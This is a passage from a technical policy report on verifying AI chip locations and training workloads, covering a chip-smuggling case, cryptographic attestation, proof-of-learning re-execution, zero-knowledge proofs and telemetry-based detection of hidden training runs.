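| Record | Who supplied it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Company-1, at the defendants' direction | Company-1 had ordered the servers |
| Deliveries to Company-1 | Supermicro | The servers had arrived, though not that they had stayed |
| Statements about the end user | The defendants and Company-1 | Only what the group claimed |
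| Data-centre leases | Chang and others | Nothing, because they were false |
| Serial numbers on the servers | Sun and another broker | Someone knew which numbers to use |
| Photos and videos | Sun | The warehouse contained objects that looked like servers |

The deliveries were real, which probably made the records of what happened afterward more convincing. But all of those records came from people who allegedly wanted the auditors to believe the servers were still there. Two of the defendants worked at Supermicro, so the company was not the independent check on its customer that it might have seemed to be.

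The compliance staff had stopped shipments and ordered audits, but the visual check at the last step could not tell a good replica from a real server. In May 2026, Fortune quoted a commentator who called the site a "Potemkin warehouse" that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect, which is a little unfair given the staff's efforts. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier board-led inquiry at Supermicro in 2024 also found no evidence that anyone was evading export controls, although prosecutors say the scheme had begun around October 2023.

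Serial numbers can still be strong evidence if they come from someone with no reason to deceive the verifier. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, a New York Times investigation by Zhao, Wee and colleagues, traced nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. The reporters matched serial numbers in Chinese corporate filings, many of them registered with China's central bank, to the manufacturers' records. The companies presumably filed these numbers for financial reasons, without American inspectors in mind. But the match does not show when the servers arrived or what they have computed.

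Labels can also hide real chips. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a separate case in Houston allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on equipment with those of a nonexistent brand. An inspector counting Nvidia labels would have found too few chips there and too many in Company-1's warehouse.

### How a chip proves its identity

Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it. Cryptographic attestation instead relies on a secret that the chip can use without revealing.

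The secret is a private key, a long random number that the manufacturer fixes in the chip's circuitry. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to the chip with a particular serial number. Nvidia has built such keys into its main data-centre chips since the H100.

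To test a chip, the verifier sends it a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip hashes its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, joins that hash to the challenge and signs the result:

$$s = \text{Sign}_{k}(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $k$ is the private key, $r$ the challenge and $m$ the firmware hash. The verifier checks the signature $s$ with the public key in the chip's certificate and checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key. It then compares $m$ with the manufacturer's list of approved firmware and the serial number with the operator's inventory.

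The challenge has to be new every time, or an operator could record a valid reply while the chip was in the warehouse and replay it after the chip had left. A typical challenge is 256 bits long, so an operator has no realistic chance of having recorded the right reply.

A replica fails this test because it lacks the private key needed to sign a new challenge, even if its builder has copied the serial number, public key and certificate. A real server cannot answer the challenge while it is switched off, so the inspector has to choose some of the boxed servers and have the operator unpack and start them. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, and an ordinary warehouse may not be able to power many at once, but the inspector can test them one at a time. If all 2,107 servers in the August audit were replicas, the first test would have exposed the scheme. If some were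 real, the inspector would have needed to test a random sample, with its size set by the formulas for chip inventories.

### Using reply times to check a location

Attestation alone shows that a real chip is switched on somewhere. A replica in a warehouse could pass the challenge over the internet to the real chip in China and return a perfectly valid signature. The extra distance takes time, however, and no signal travels faster than light. If the verifier's test server is in a known place and receives the reply after time $t$, the chip cannot be further away than

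$$d = \frac{c\,(t - t_0)}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and $t_0$ is the shortest time in which the chip can produce a signature. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of travel time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, but a cautious verifier uses the speed of light because a radio link can come close to it.

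Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Singapore. A test server there gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, not counting the time taken to sign it, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so it cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy, so the verifier should repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

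The chip's signing time limits the precision. If signing takes 10 milliseconds longer than $t_0$, the limit in this example grows from 600 to 2,100 kilometres, enough to include the Chinese island of Hainan. Hanoi is also less than 200 kilometres from China, so even a reply after 2 milliseconds does not show which side of the border the chip is on.

All of this assumes that the private key has stayed inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in the Singapore warehouse, and the device would respond promptly while the chip ran in China.

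### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a way to collect data from installed chips. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators, now called Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a small program on each server, and Nvidia promised to publish the program's source code. The program collects telemetry such as power use, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic, errors and the state of the connections between chips, as well as software configuration details. It sends this data to an Nvidia-hosted dashboard that can group servers by site. According to Nvidia, the program is read-only, so it can't change a chip's settings or switch the chip off. Nvidia has also developed software that checks a chip's location by measuring the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

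The service's most useful feature for evidence is that Nvidia keeps a copy of the readings, so an operator can't quietly revise them later. But the operator controls the server that runs the program, so it could send false readings in the first place. Publishing the code shows outsiders what the original version does but doesn't stop an operator from running a modified one. A signature made inside the chip is much harder to fake than a temperature reading that ordinary software passes on.

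Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. A voluntary service is also unlikely to attract smugglers, so Nvidia's decision in late 2026 to require tracking for cloud providers outside the United States could matter more than the number of chips already enrolled. DNA India describes the decision as a plan to require overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of Nvidia's chips. Zhao and colleagues report that Nvidia maintains it has complied with US export law.

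Under such a requirement, Company-1's servers that left for China in the spring of 2025 would have stopped reporting, or replied too slowly, months before the August audit. But Company-1 could have claimed that they were still in their boxes. To prevent this excuse, Nvidia would need to set a deadline for every server's first report and hold back further deliveries if too many miss it. That could work well against a customer that keeps ordering for two years, but less well if senior people at the seller were trying to get such holds lifted, as prosecutors allege of Supermicro.

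The rule could also miss buyers who are not cloud providers. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Tampa case allege that a real-estate company that had never completed a deal bought chips bound for China. Export licences may catch some of these buyers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

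### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. House members introduced a companion version. The original text would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export, starting 180 days after the bill becomes law. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with its location check. Compulsory location tracking was still a proposal when the Supermicro case began in March 2026, as Jacobs notes in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*.

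Jacobs reports that industry leaders doubt such measures will fully stop the illicit trade. They are probably right, but the bill can still be useful. Company-1's purchases allegedly continued for about two years, and a check that revealed missing servers within a month would have left far less time for them. Nvidia argues that diverted servers are often short-lived because they get no official support or software updates. This might matter to someone who wants to rent out chips for years, but it matters less for a training run, which can be over in a few months. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 54 days.

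Security is a more serious objection. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hidden controls in chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. But a location check needs only a signed reply to a challenge, not the power to disable the chip. The objection applies more strongly to later additions, and the bill asks the government to study further security mechanisms. Foreign customers may not trust a promise that the checks will never become an off switch. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building such functions.

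Opponents can also argue that tracking would drive customers to other suppliers. Nvidia's plan to require tracking weakens that argument, since a legal duty would at least also apply to its American competitors.

### What the signature leaves open

The verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia, or anyone who stole its signing key, could issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist or give one chip's identity to another. A US regulator may accept this risk, but a Chinese verifier checking American data centres probably would not, and an American verifier would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by giving the verifier a hash of all the public keys in each production batch before selling the chips, which would stop it from adding identities afterwards. Only factory inspections could show that the original list was accurate.

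Chips that nobody has enrolled never receive a challenge. They include older models without a suitable key, chips that smugglers moved before any requirement applied, and chips in clusters with no outside connection. An attestation system can show only that they are missing from the chips that responded. The manufacturer's sales records could then identify the missing chips and their last known owners, though some of the chips will be broken or in storage.

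A valid signature also does not connect the chip to a job. A chip can answer a challenge at noon and start a forbidden training run at one o'clock, with the same firmware and in the same rack. The scheduler log does record jobs, but it normally identifies servers, not the chips inside them.

Job records that carry chip identifiers could join the two. When a job starts, the operator's software writes an entry $x$ with the run number, the hashes of the code and of the starting checkpoint, and the serial numbers of the assigned chips. The verifier supplies a new random number $v$, and the software combines the two into a challenge:

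$$r = H(v \,\|\, x)$$

Every chip assigned to the job signs $r$. The operator cannot later change the entry or substitute other chips without invalidating the signatures. Repeating the exchange every hour, with a new $v$ each time, would show that the same chips stayed available throughout. If a chip broke down, its replacement would take its place in the list.

The amount of data is modest. One common type of signature takes 96 bytes, so a job on 16,384 chips, the number in Meta's Llama 3 run, would produce about 1.6 megabytes per round. Hourly rounds for 54 days would produce about 2 gigabytes. Interrupting the chips might be harder for the operator than storing the results, and someone would have to test whether the interruptions slow training.

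With these signatures, a verifier could find a chip that the operator had assigned to two full-time jobs at once, or chips that responded from the building but weren't listed in any job. It could also check the 200 servers in the earlier example that an administrator had marked as "under repair". If none of their 1,600 chips responded for a month and the manufacturer had received none of them back, the verifier would have reason to doubt that the servers were under repair.

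The signatures would still show only which chips the operator had assigned to a declared job. Unless each chip also measures the program it is running, 2,048 chips could sign the entry for a permitted run every hour and spend the rest of the hour on a different run.

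## Identifying a workload by re-running parts of it: Shavit's design and its successors

A chip's memory can show what the chip computed, which its signature doesn't. While a chip is training a model, its memory contains the model's weights, which change at every step. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a monitoring system around this. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) He left several parts of the design as open problems, and much of the later research on verifying training relates to one of them.

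### Fingerprints from the chip's memory

Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware briefly stops the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, copies the shard to the operator's storage and hashes it. The hash serves as a fingerprint of the run. The firmware either keeps it in a part of the chip's memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing is random so that the operator can't load harmless weights shortly before each stop.

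The operator also keeps a training transcript of every run. The transcript consists of the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints.

An inspector later picks some of the operator's chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads off the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the operator has to supply the matching shard and a transcript that explains how those weights came to be on that chip. Refusing would itself suggest guilt, as in a financial audit. Small runs need transcripts too, because an inspector can't tell from a shard alone how large a run it came from.

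A transcript contains most of what an AI company wants to keep secret. In Shavit's design, the operator therefore gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript and loads the transcript's files onto a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, runs the verifier's tests and reports whether the transcript passed.

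### How many chips to inspect

A chip is useful to the inspector only if it took part in the forbidden run and saved a fingerprint during it. The share of such chips in the operator's stock is

$$d = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the size of the run in FLOP, $a$ is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, $T$ is the length of the run in days, $C$ is the number of chips the operator owns, and $f$ is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. The fraction is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs. The part in brackets is the probability that a chip saves at least one fingerprint in $T$ days.

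One of Shavit's examples is a run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, almost exactly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. He assumes that an H100 performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ a day, so the run needs about 3,820 chips for 30 days. With $f = 0.1$, 95 per cent of them save a fingerprint in that time. If the operator owns 100,000 chips, $d$ is about 3.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of finding one of these chips, the formula for sampling an inventory gives

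$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.9)}{\ln(1 - 0.036)} \approx 63$$

Inspecting 63 chips every 30 days comes to about 770 inspections a year, which agrees with the 771 in Shavit's paper. The number falls steeply as the run gets larger. With the same stock of chips, the verifier would need 13,300 inspections a year to catch a run the size of the original Chinchilla ($5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP), but 60 for a run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

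Shavit deliberately assumes that the operator achieves 100 per cent chip utilisation. At a more realistic 40 per cent, the example run would occupy about 9,550 chips for 30 days, and 25 inspections would be enough. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would lower the detection probability by less than 5 per cent, because more rounds of inspection would take place during the run.

The guarantee is weaker near the limit. A fingerprint taken before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, and catching smaller violations as reliably would take more inspections.

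Shavit assumes that the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of this size anywhere would then take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI estimates that there are now about 20 million frontier AI chips, which would double the number of inspections if they were as fast as Shavit assumes.

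Chips that save no fingerprints are a bigger problem than the number of inspectors. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lack the security features the design needs. AI chips also run climate models and other programs, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish these from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and an operator with 3,820 exempt H100s could do the entire example run on them.

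### Re-running the steps between two checkpoints

The verifier still has to tell a true transcript from an invented one. Repeating the whole run would settle this, but would take as much compute as the original. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only parts of it. They mainly had in mind disputes over who had trained a model, and companies that distribute training to computers they don't trust. In their method, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals as checkpoints and records which data was used between them, along with hashes of that data. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow it and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

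A model with a single weight, $w$, shows why this is informative. The model predicts $y$ by multiplying $x$ by $w$, and after each example the training program corrects the weight:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \times (y - wx) \times x$$

Take two training examples, A ($x=2$, $y=6$) and B ($x=1$, $y=5$), and a starting weight of 1. After A, the weight is $1 + 0.1 \times 4 \times 2 = 1.8$. After B, it is $1.8 + 0.1 \times 3.2 \times 1 = 2.12$. Any change to the history leads somewhere else:

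| Starting weight | Training data, in order | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 2.12 |
| 1 | B, A | 2.04 |
| 1 | A, then B with $y=4$ | 2.02 |
| 1.5 | A, B | 2.39 |

Suppose a log entry contains hashes of the starting checkpoint, the data in order and the final checkpoint. The operator hands over the files, the verifier confirms that they match the hashes, and the re-run gives 2.12. The entry then belongs to a computation that leads from the starting checkpoint to the final one, rather than to another job with the same name. Plenty of other data would also lead to 2.12 when there is only one weight, but a real checkpoint has billions of weights, and the re-run has to match all of them.

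The weight fingerprints in Shavit's design connect the transcript to a particular chip. If a chip saved the hash of 1.8 halfway through, the operator can't explain it with a transcript that puts B before A, because in that order the weight goes from 1 to 1.4 to 2.04.

The verifier also has to check which weights the run started from. Jia and colleagues apply a statistical test to see whether the starting weights look random. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own transcript. Without this rule, an operator could present one long run as several short ones, each below the limit. Shavit proposes starting every run from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate the starting weights.

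Jia and colleagues re-run only the segments in which the weights changed most, to save work. Shavit notes that later papers showed that forged transcripts could pass these checks.

### Fixing the data before training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded by requiring the operator to calculate the random seed from hashes of its entire dataset. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document gives different starting weights and a completely different order. The operator therefore has to settle on the data before it knows what weights the run will produce, and can't tailor the data to them afterwards.

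Choi and colleagues also found a cheap test for invented checkpoints. A language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. They measure it by comparing the model's loss, or prediction error, on a piece of training text $t$ with its average loss on text it has never seen:

$$M(t, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } t$$

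$W$ is the checkpoint. If the transcript is true, $M$ should jump at the first checkpoint after the model saw $t$. To measure this, the verifier only has to run the model, which takes much less computation than training it. Testing 1 per cent of the data in every segment takes about 1.3 per cent of the original run's compute. For a run the size of Llama 3's, that would still be about 400,000 GPU-hours, or 2,000 chips running for just over eight days.

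In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs, contained artificial checkpoints, or listed data the model had never seen. The memory effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of open models, and was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test a model's memory of text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to one segment, the memory test did not detect it. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running it gave a different result. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection. This matters little when enforcing a limit on compute, but it matters a lot when enforcing a ban on particular data or looking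 for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific input triggers.

The method does not cover reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the operator has no complete dataset to hash beforehand. The training that OpenAI said it had paused in the summer of 2026 was reinforcement learning.

### Why two chips give different answers

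An honest re-run will usually not give exactly the same weights. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

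A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models with the same software, data order and seed on three types of Nvidia GPU. The weights differed between GPU types, and the differences grew as training went on.

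The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the re-run's error by the distance the weights moved in that segment:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's result. In the one-weight example, an honest re-run on another chip might give 2.1201 instead of 2.12, a relative error of about 0.01 per cent. Re-running with the examples in the wrong order gives 2.04, an error of 7.4 per cent. A tolerance of 1 per cent would accept the first result and reject the second.

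The gap may be narrower for real models. According to Jia and colleagues, the right tolerance depends on the hardware, model, data, settings and number of steps between checkpoints, so the verifier has to calibrate it for each case. Anything within the tolerance passes, including small deliberate changes to the weights.

Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance. In their scheme, the operator calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model, which usually removes the small differences between chips. The rounding fails to do this when two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the chips were rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one chip would become 2 and 2.5001 on the other would become 3. The operator therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the verifier copies those choices.

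They tested this by training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and by fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on Shakespeare. Every pairing of the three GPU types (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical weights. Training took the operator 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log took up about 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. Saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as the original proof-of-learning would require for comparable accuracy, would have taken 2.78 gigabytes per step.

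Exact results make disputes much easier to settle, because the two sides only have to check whether two hashes are equal instead of arguing about whether an error is small enough. If the operator and the verifier disagree about the final weights, they compare checkpoint hashes from halfway through the run, then from the middle of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the first disputed segment, and a judge has to re-run only that one.

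The rounding log doesn't scale well, though. For GPT-2, trained on 512 tokens per step, the log took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 580 petabytes, and a larger model needs more space per token. The verifier used almost none of the log, because it had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many machines to future work.

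### Exact re-execution in 2025 and 2026

More recent work avoids the log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library that does this, with an overhead of around 60 per cent when training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100. *Verde* also has at least two servers run the same program so that each can check the other, so the total is at least three times the normal compute.

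Gensyn, a company that sells training on other people's computers, used the library for a complete pre-training run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting language model, which has 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same weights down to the last bit. Besides fixing the order of addition, the team had to make the random numbers and the order of the data independent of the type and number of chips. Gensyn has published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. One machine couldn't feasibly repeat the whole run, so the company hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

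Exactness adds less overhead if the verifier has the same type of chip as the operator. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. This is a good argument for Shavit's suggestion of a separate neutral cluster for each type of chip. The overhead could be much higher for very large models because engineers often split their individual layers across several chips. The available settings that make those chips combine their results in a fixed order reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

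Perfect reproducibility also removes one kind of evidence about the hardware. OPEN-1B's random-number generator produces the same starting weights on any chip, so a model trained this way would not contain the traces that led DePue to infer that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips.

Storage is the other large requirement. Suppose that Meta had divided the Llama 3 run into 1,000 segments and that 5 per cent of them were false. Re-running 59 random segments would give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, but would take 1.8 million GPU-hours. With 10,000 segments, the same 59 checks would take about 180,000 GPU-hours. But each segment needs its own saved copy of the weights, which takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would fill roughly 8 petabytes. The optimiser state, a set of running averages that the software needs to resume training, would add more. *OVIG* (2026)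 includes it in every saved state because a re-run without it would go wrong.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) saves space by keeping fewer checkpoints. If the verifier picks a segment whose starting checkpoint is missing, it recalculates from the nearest earlier one. In *SciCheck* (2026), the operator ends each epoch, or pass through the training data, by publishing a commitment to all of that epoch's checkpoints. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, decides which segments the verifier will check. The operator keeps the checkpoints needed for those segments and deletes the rest. The largest language models may see most of their data only once, so an epoch could last for the whole run, and the random selection would have to happen more than once per epoch.

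Once the other segments are deleted, nobody can check them if new suspicions arise. One false segment among 10,000 would also escape 59 random checks more than 99 per cent of the time.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close this gap by taking a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update. Their software multiplies the weights by fixed random vectors and hashes the result, then replays a random selection of updates in full. A secret change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in a replay. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, it increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

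The practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the operator's own machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the operator can't copy or alter this program without breaking the record. That may be reasonable for their intended users, researchers who want to prove that a published result is honest, but a verifier who suspects a state should not rely on it. Their largest model has only about 1/200 as many parameters as Llama 3.

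### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require someone to see the operator's data and weights, or at least a neutral cluster to hold them. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. It is a file that lets the verifier confirm that a program produced a stated result from inputs the operator has committed to, without seeing those inputs. The verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but the operator needs far longer to produce it.

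Early proofs of training were slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. Re-executing a comparable step with their own method took six seconds. Proofs have since become faster, mostly because researchers prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes about 17 to 31 seconds per step, but covers only a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of additional weights. VeriLoRA, a similar system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review, needs about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a million steps one after another would take nearly eight years.

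*zkLLMPoT* (2026) also reaches 13 billion parameters, and needs only 131 seconds. The operator commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses some test text, and the proof shows how well the committed weights predict it. The proof doesn't cover calculating or applying weight updates, so it gives a verifier very little evidence about how the model was trained or whether a training run took place.

Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this is a limit of existing methods, which try to prove everything and replace the chip's floating-point arithmetic with a kind that is easier to prove. Under their plan, published in June 2026, the operator commits to its data, starting weights and model design before the run. During the run, it commits to hashes of intermediate results. The verifier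 later picks random steps, which the operator repeats on its own chips. The operator then proves that a random sample of the operations was correct and that the values match the earlier hashes. The verifier can also compare the hashes with recordings of the traffic between servers, which are not written by the operator.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a run like Llama 3's, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips' results repeatable, and the estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable prototype to take about 36 months and list thirteen problems that researchers would have to solve first, so their title overstates their evidence. The plan does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement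 learning, so it can't be used for DeepSeek-V3 or the training that OpenAI paused.

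## Telling training from other work by telemetry and supply current: three experiments of 2026

Re-running parts of a workload can confirm what an operator declares, but not that the operator's chips did nothing else. For example, a server logged as "under repair" has no declared checkpoints to re-run. A verifier may still be able to tell whether its chips are training something, because training makes a chip draw power in a recognisable pattern. Three experiments published in 2026 tested how reliably software can detect that pattern. Their methods identify only the class of workload, not which model a chip is training.

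### What training looks like from outside

A chip goes through the same three phases in every training step. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Then it updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

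Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) write in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update is the easiest phase of a training step to recognise. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and the current dips. In some of their runs with models of 13 and 14 billion parameters, a full step took 1.24 seconds, so a five-second recording would contain about four dips.

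Training on many chips adds a larger, regular swing in power, because the chips compute almost in lockstep and then pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power demand of data centres, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80 per cent during these pauses. A job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The computing phase typically takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

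A single snapshot of a chip is not enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. They also argue that training can be recognised by its energy use, because it uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. But a verifier outside the chip doesn't know how many tokens it processed, and inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy. The pattern of energy use over time is therefore more informative than the total.

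### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry that Nvidia GPUs already provide. Their nine counters cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the server. Reading these counters once a second does not measurably slow the chip. A detailed profiling tool that earlier researchers used made programs take at least 13 times as long.

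The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. Some runs used up to eight GPUs in one server. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining or idling. In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

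Their software divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as how much the power varied and how regularly its pattern repeated. A random forest then classified each window as training or other work. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the window's statistics, and the most common result becomes the classification. On runs they had not used to build the forest, it classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of the windows from AI training and mistook 3.06 per cent of the others for training.

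The paper also reports 100 per cent accuracy on new runs of undisguised work. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.06 per cent false-positive rate, because the disguised runs were all training and so could not cause false positives. A verifier should plan for the 3.06 per cent rate.

The classifier worked well on GPU models missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine models and tested it on the ninth. Whichever model they left out, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on undisguised work.

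Disguised training was harder to detect. The classifier caught every type of disguise it had learned from examples, but when Rahman and Tajdari left one of their 20 types out of the training data, it detected 92.2 per cent of that type on average, and only 42.6 per cent of the hardest. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the average as 98.2 per cent, apparently confusing it with the accuracy on the whole data set.) The lowest figure matters more than the average because an operator would choose the disguise that works best. That figure is still far above the 3 per cent for innocent work, so a long disguised run might produce a suspicious number of flags. Disguised runs on several GPUs were much easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent.

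### A probe on the power cable

Whoever controls the server's software can falsify the readings from Rahman and Tajdari's counters, as they can with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Gargiulo and Kulp bypassed that software by putting a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that senses changes in current through the magnetic field, around the cables supplying a single H200. In practice the verifier would own the probe.

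They recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, making ten recordings of each model running inference and ten of it running each of three forms of training. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, for a total of 930 recordings. Each recording lasted five seconds, at about 10 million readings per second.

Another random forest first decided whether a recording showed AI work, and then whether that work was training or inference. It used 30 statistics, none of which depended on the absolute size of the current. On models that Gargiulo and Kulp had left out of its training data, it was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training". Accuracy was still about 95 per cent at a sampling rate 256 times lower, so a much slower and presumably cheaper recorder might be good enough.

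Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. For each disguise, they trained a detector on the other three and tested it on that one. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only an estimated 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during a weight update raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. They set the rule's threshold so that it would add no false alarms on their own undisguised recordings, so the absence of false alarms there does not show that the rule would avoid them on other workloads.

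### Comparing the current with declared work only

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current looked like the work the operator had declared, rather than whether it looked like training. Kimpson took this idea from Scher and Thiergart, who suggest that inspectors with temporary access to the operator's chips could record each permitted workload and later compare the chips' activity with these recordings. The verifier then doesn't need to foresee how an operator might disguise its training. Training also becomes harder to hide, because it has to resemble a declared workload rather than merely look unlike training.

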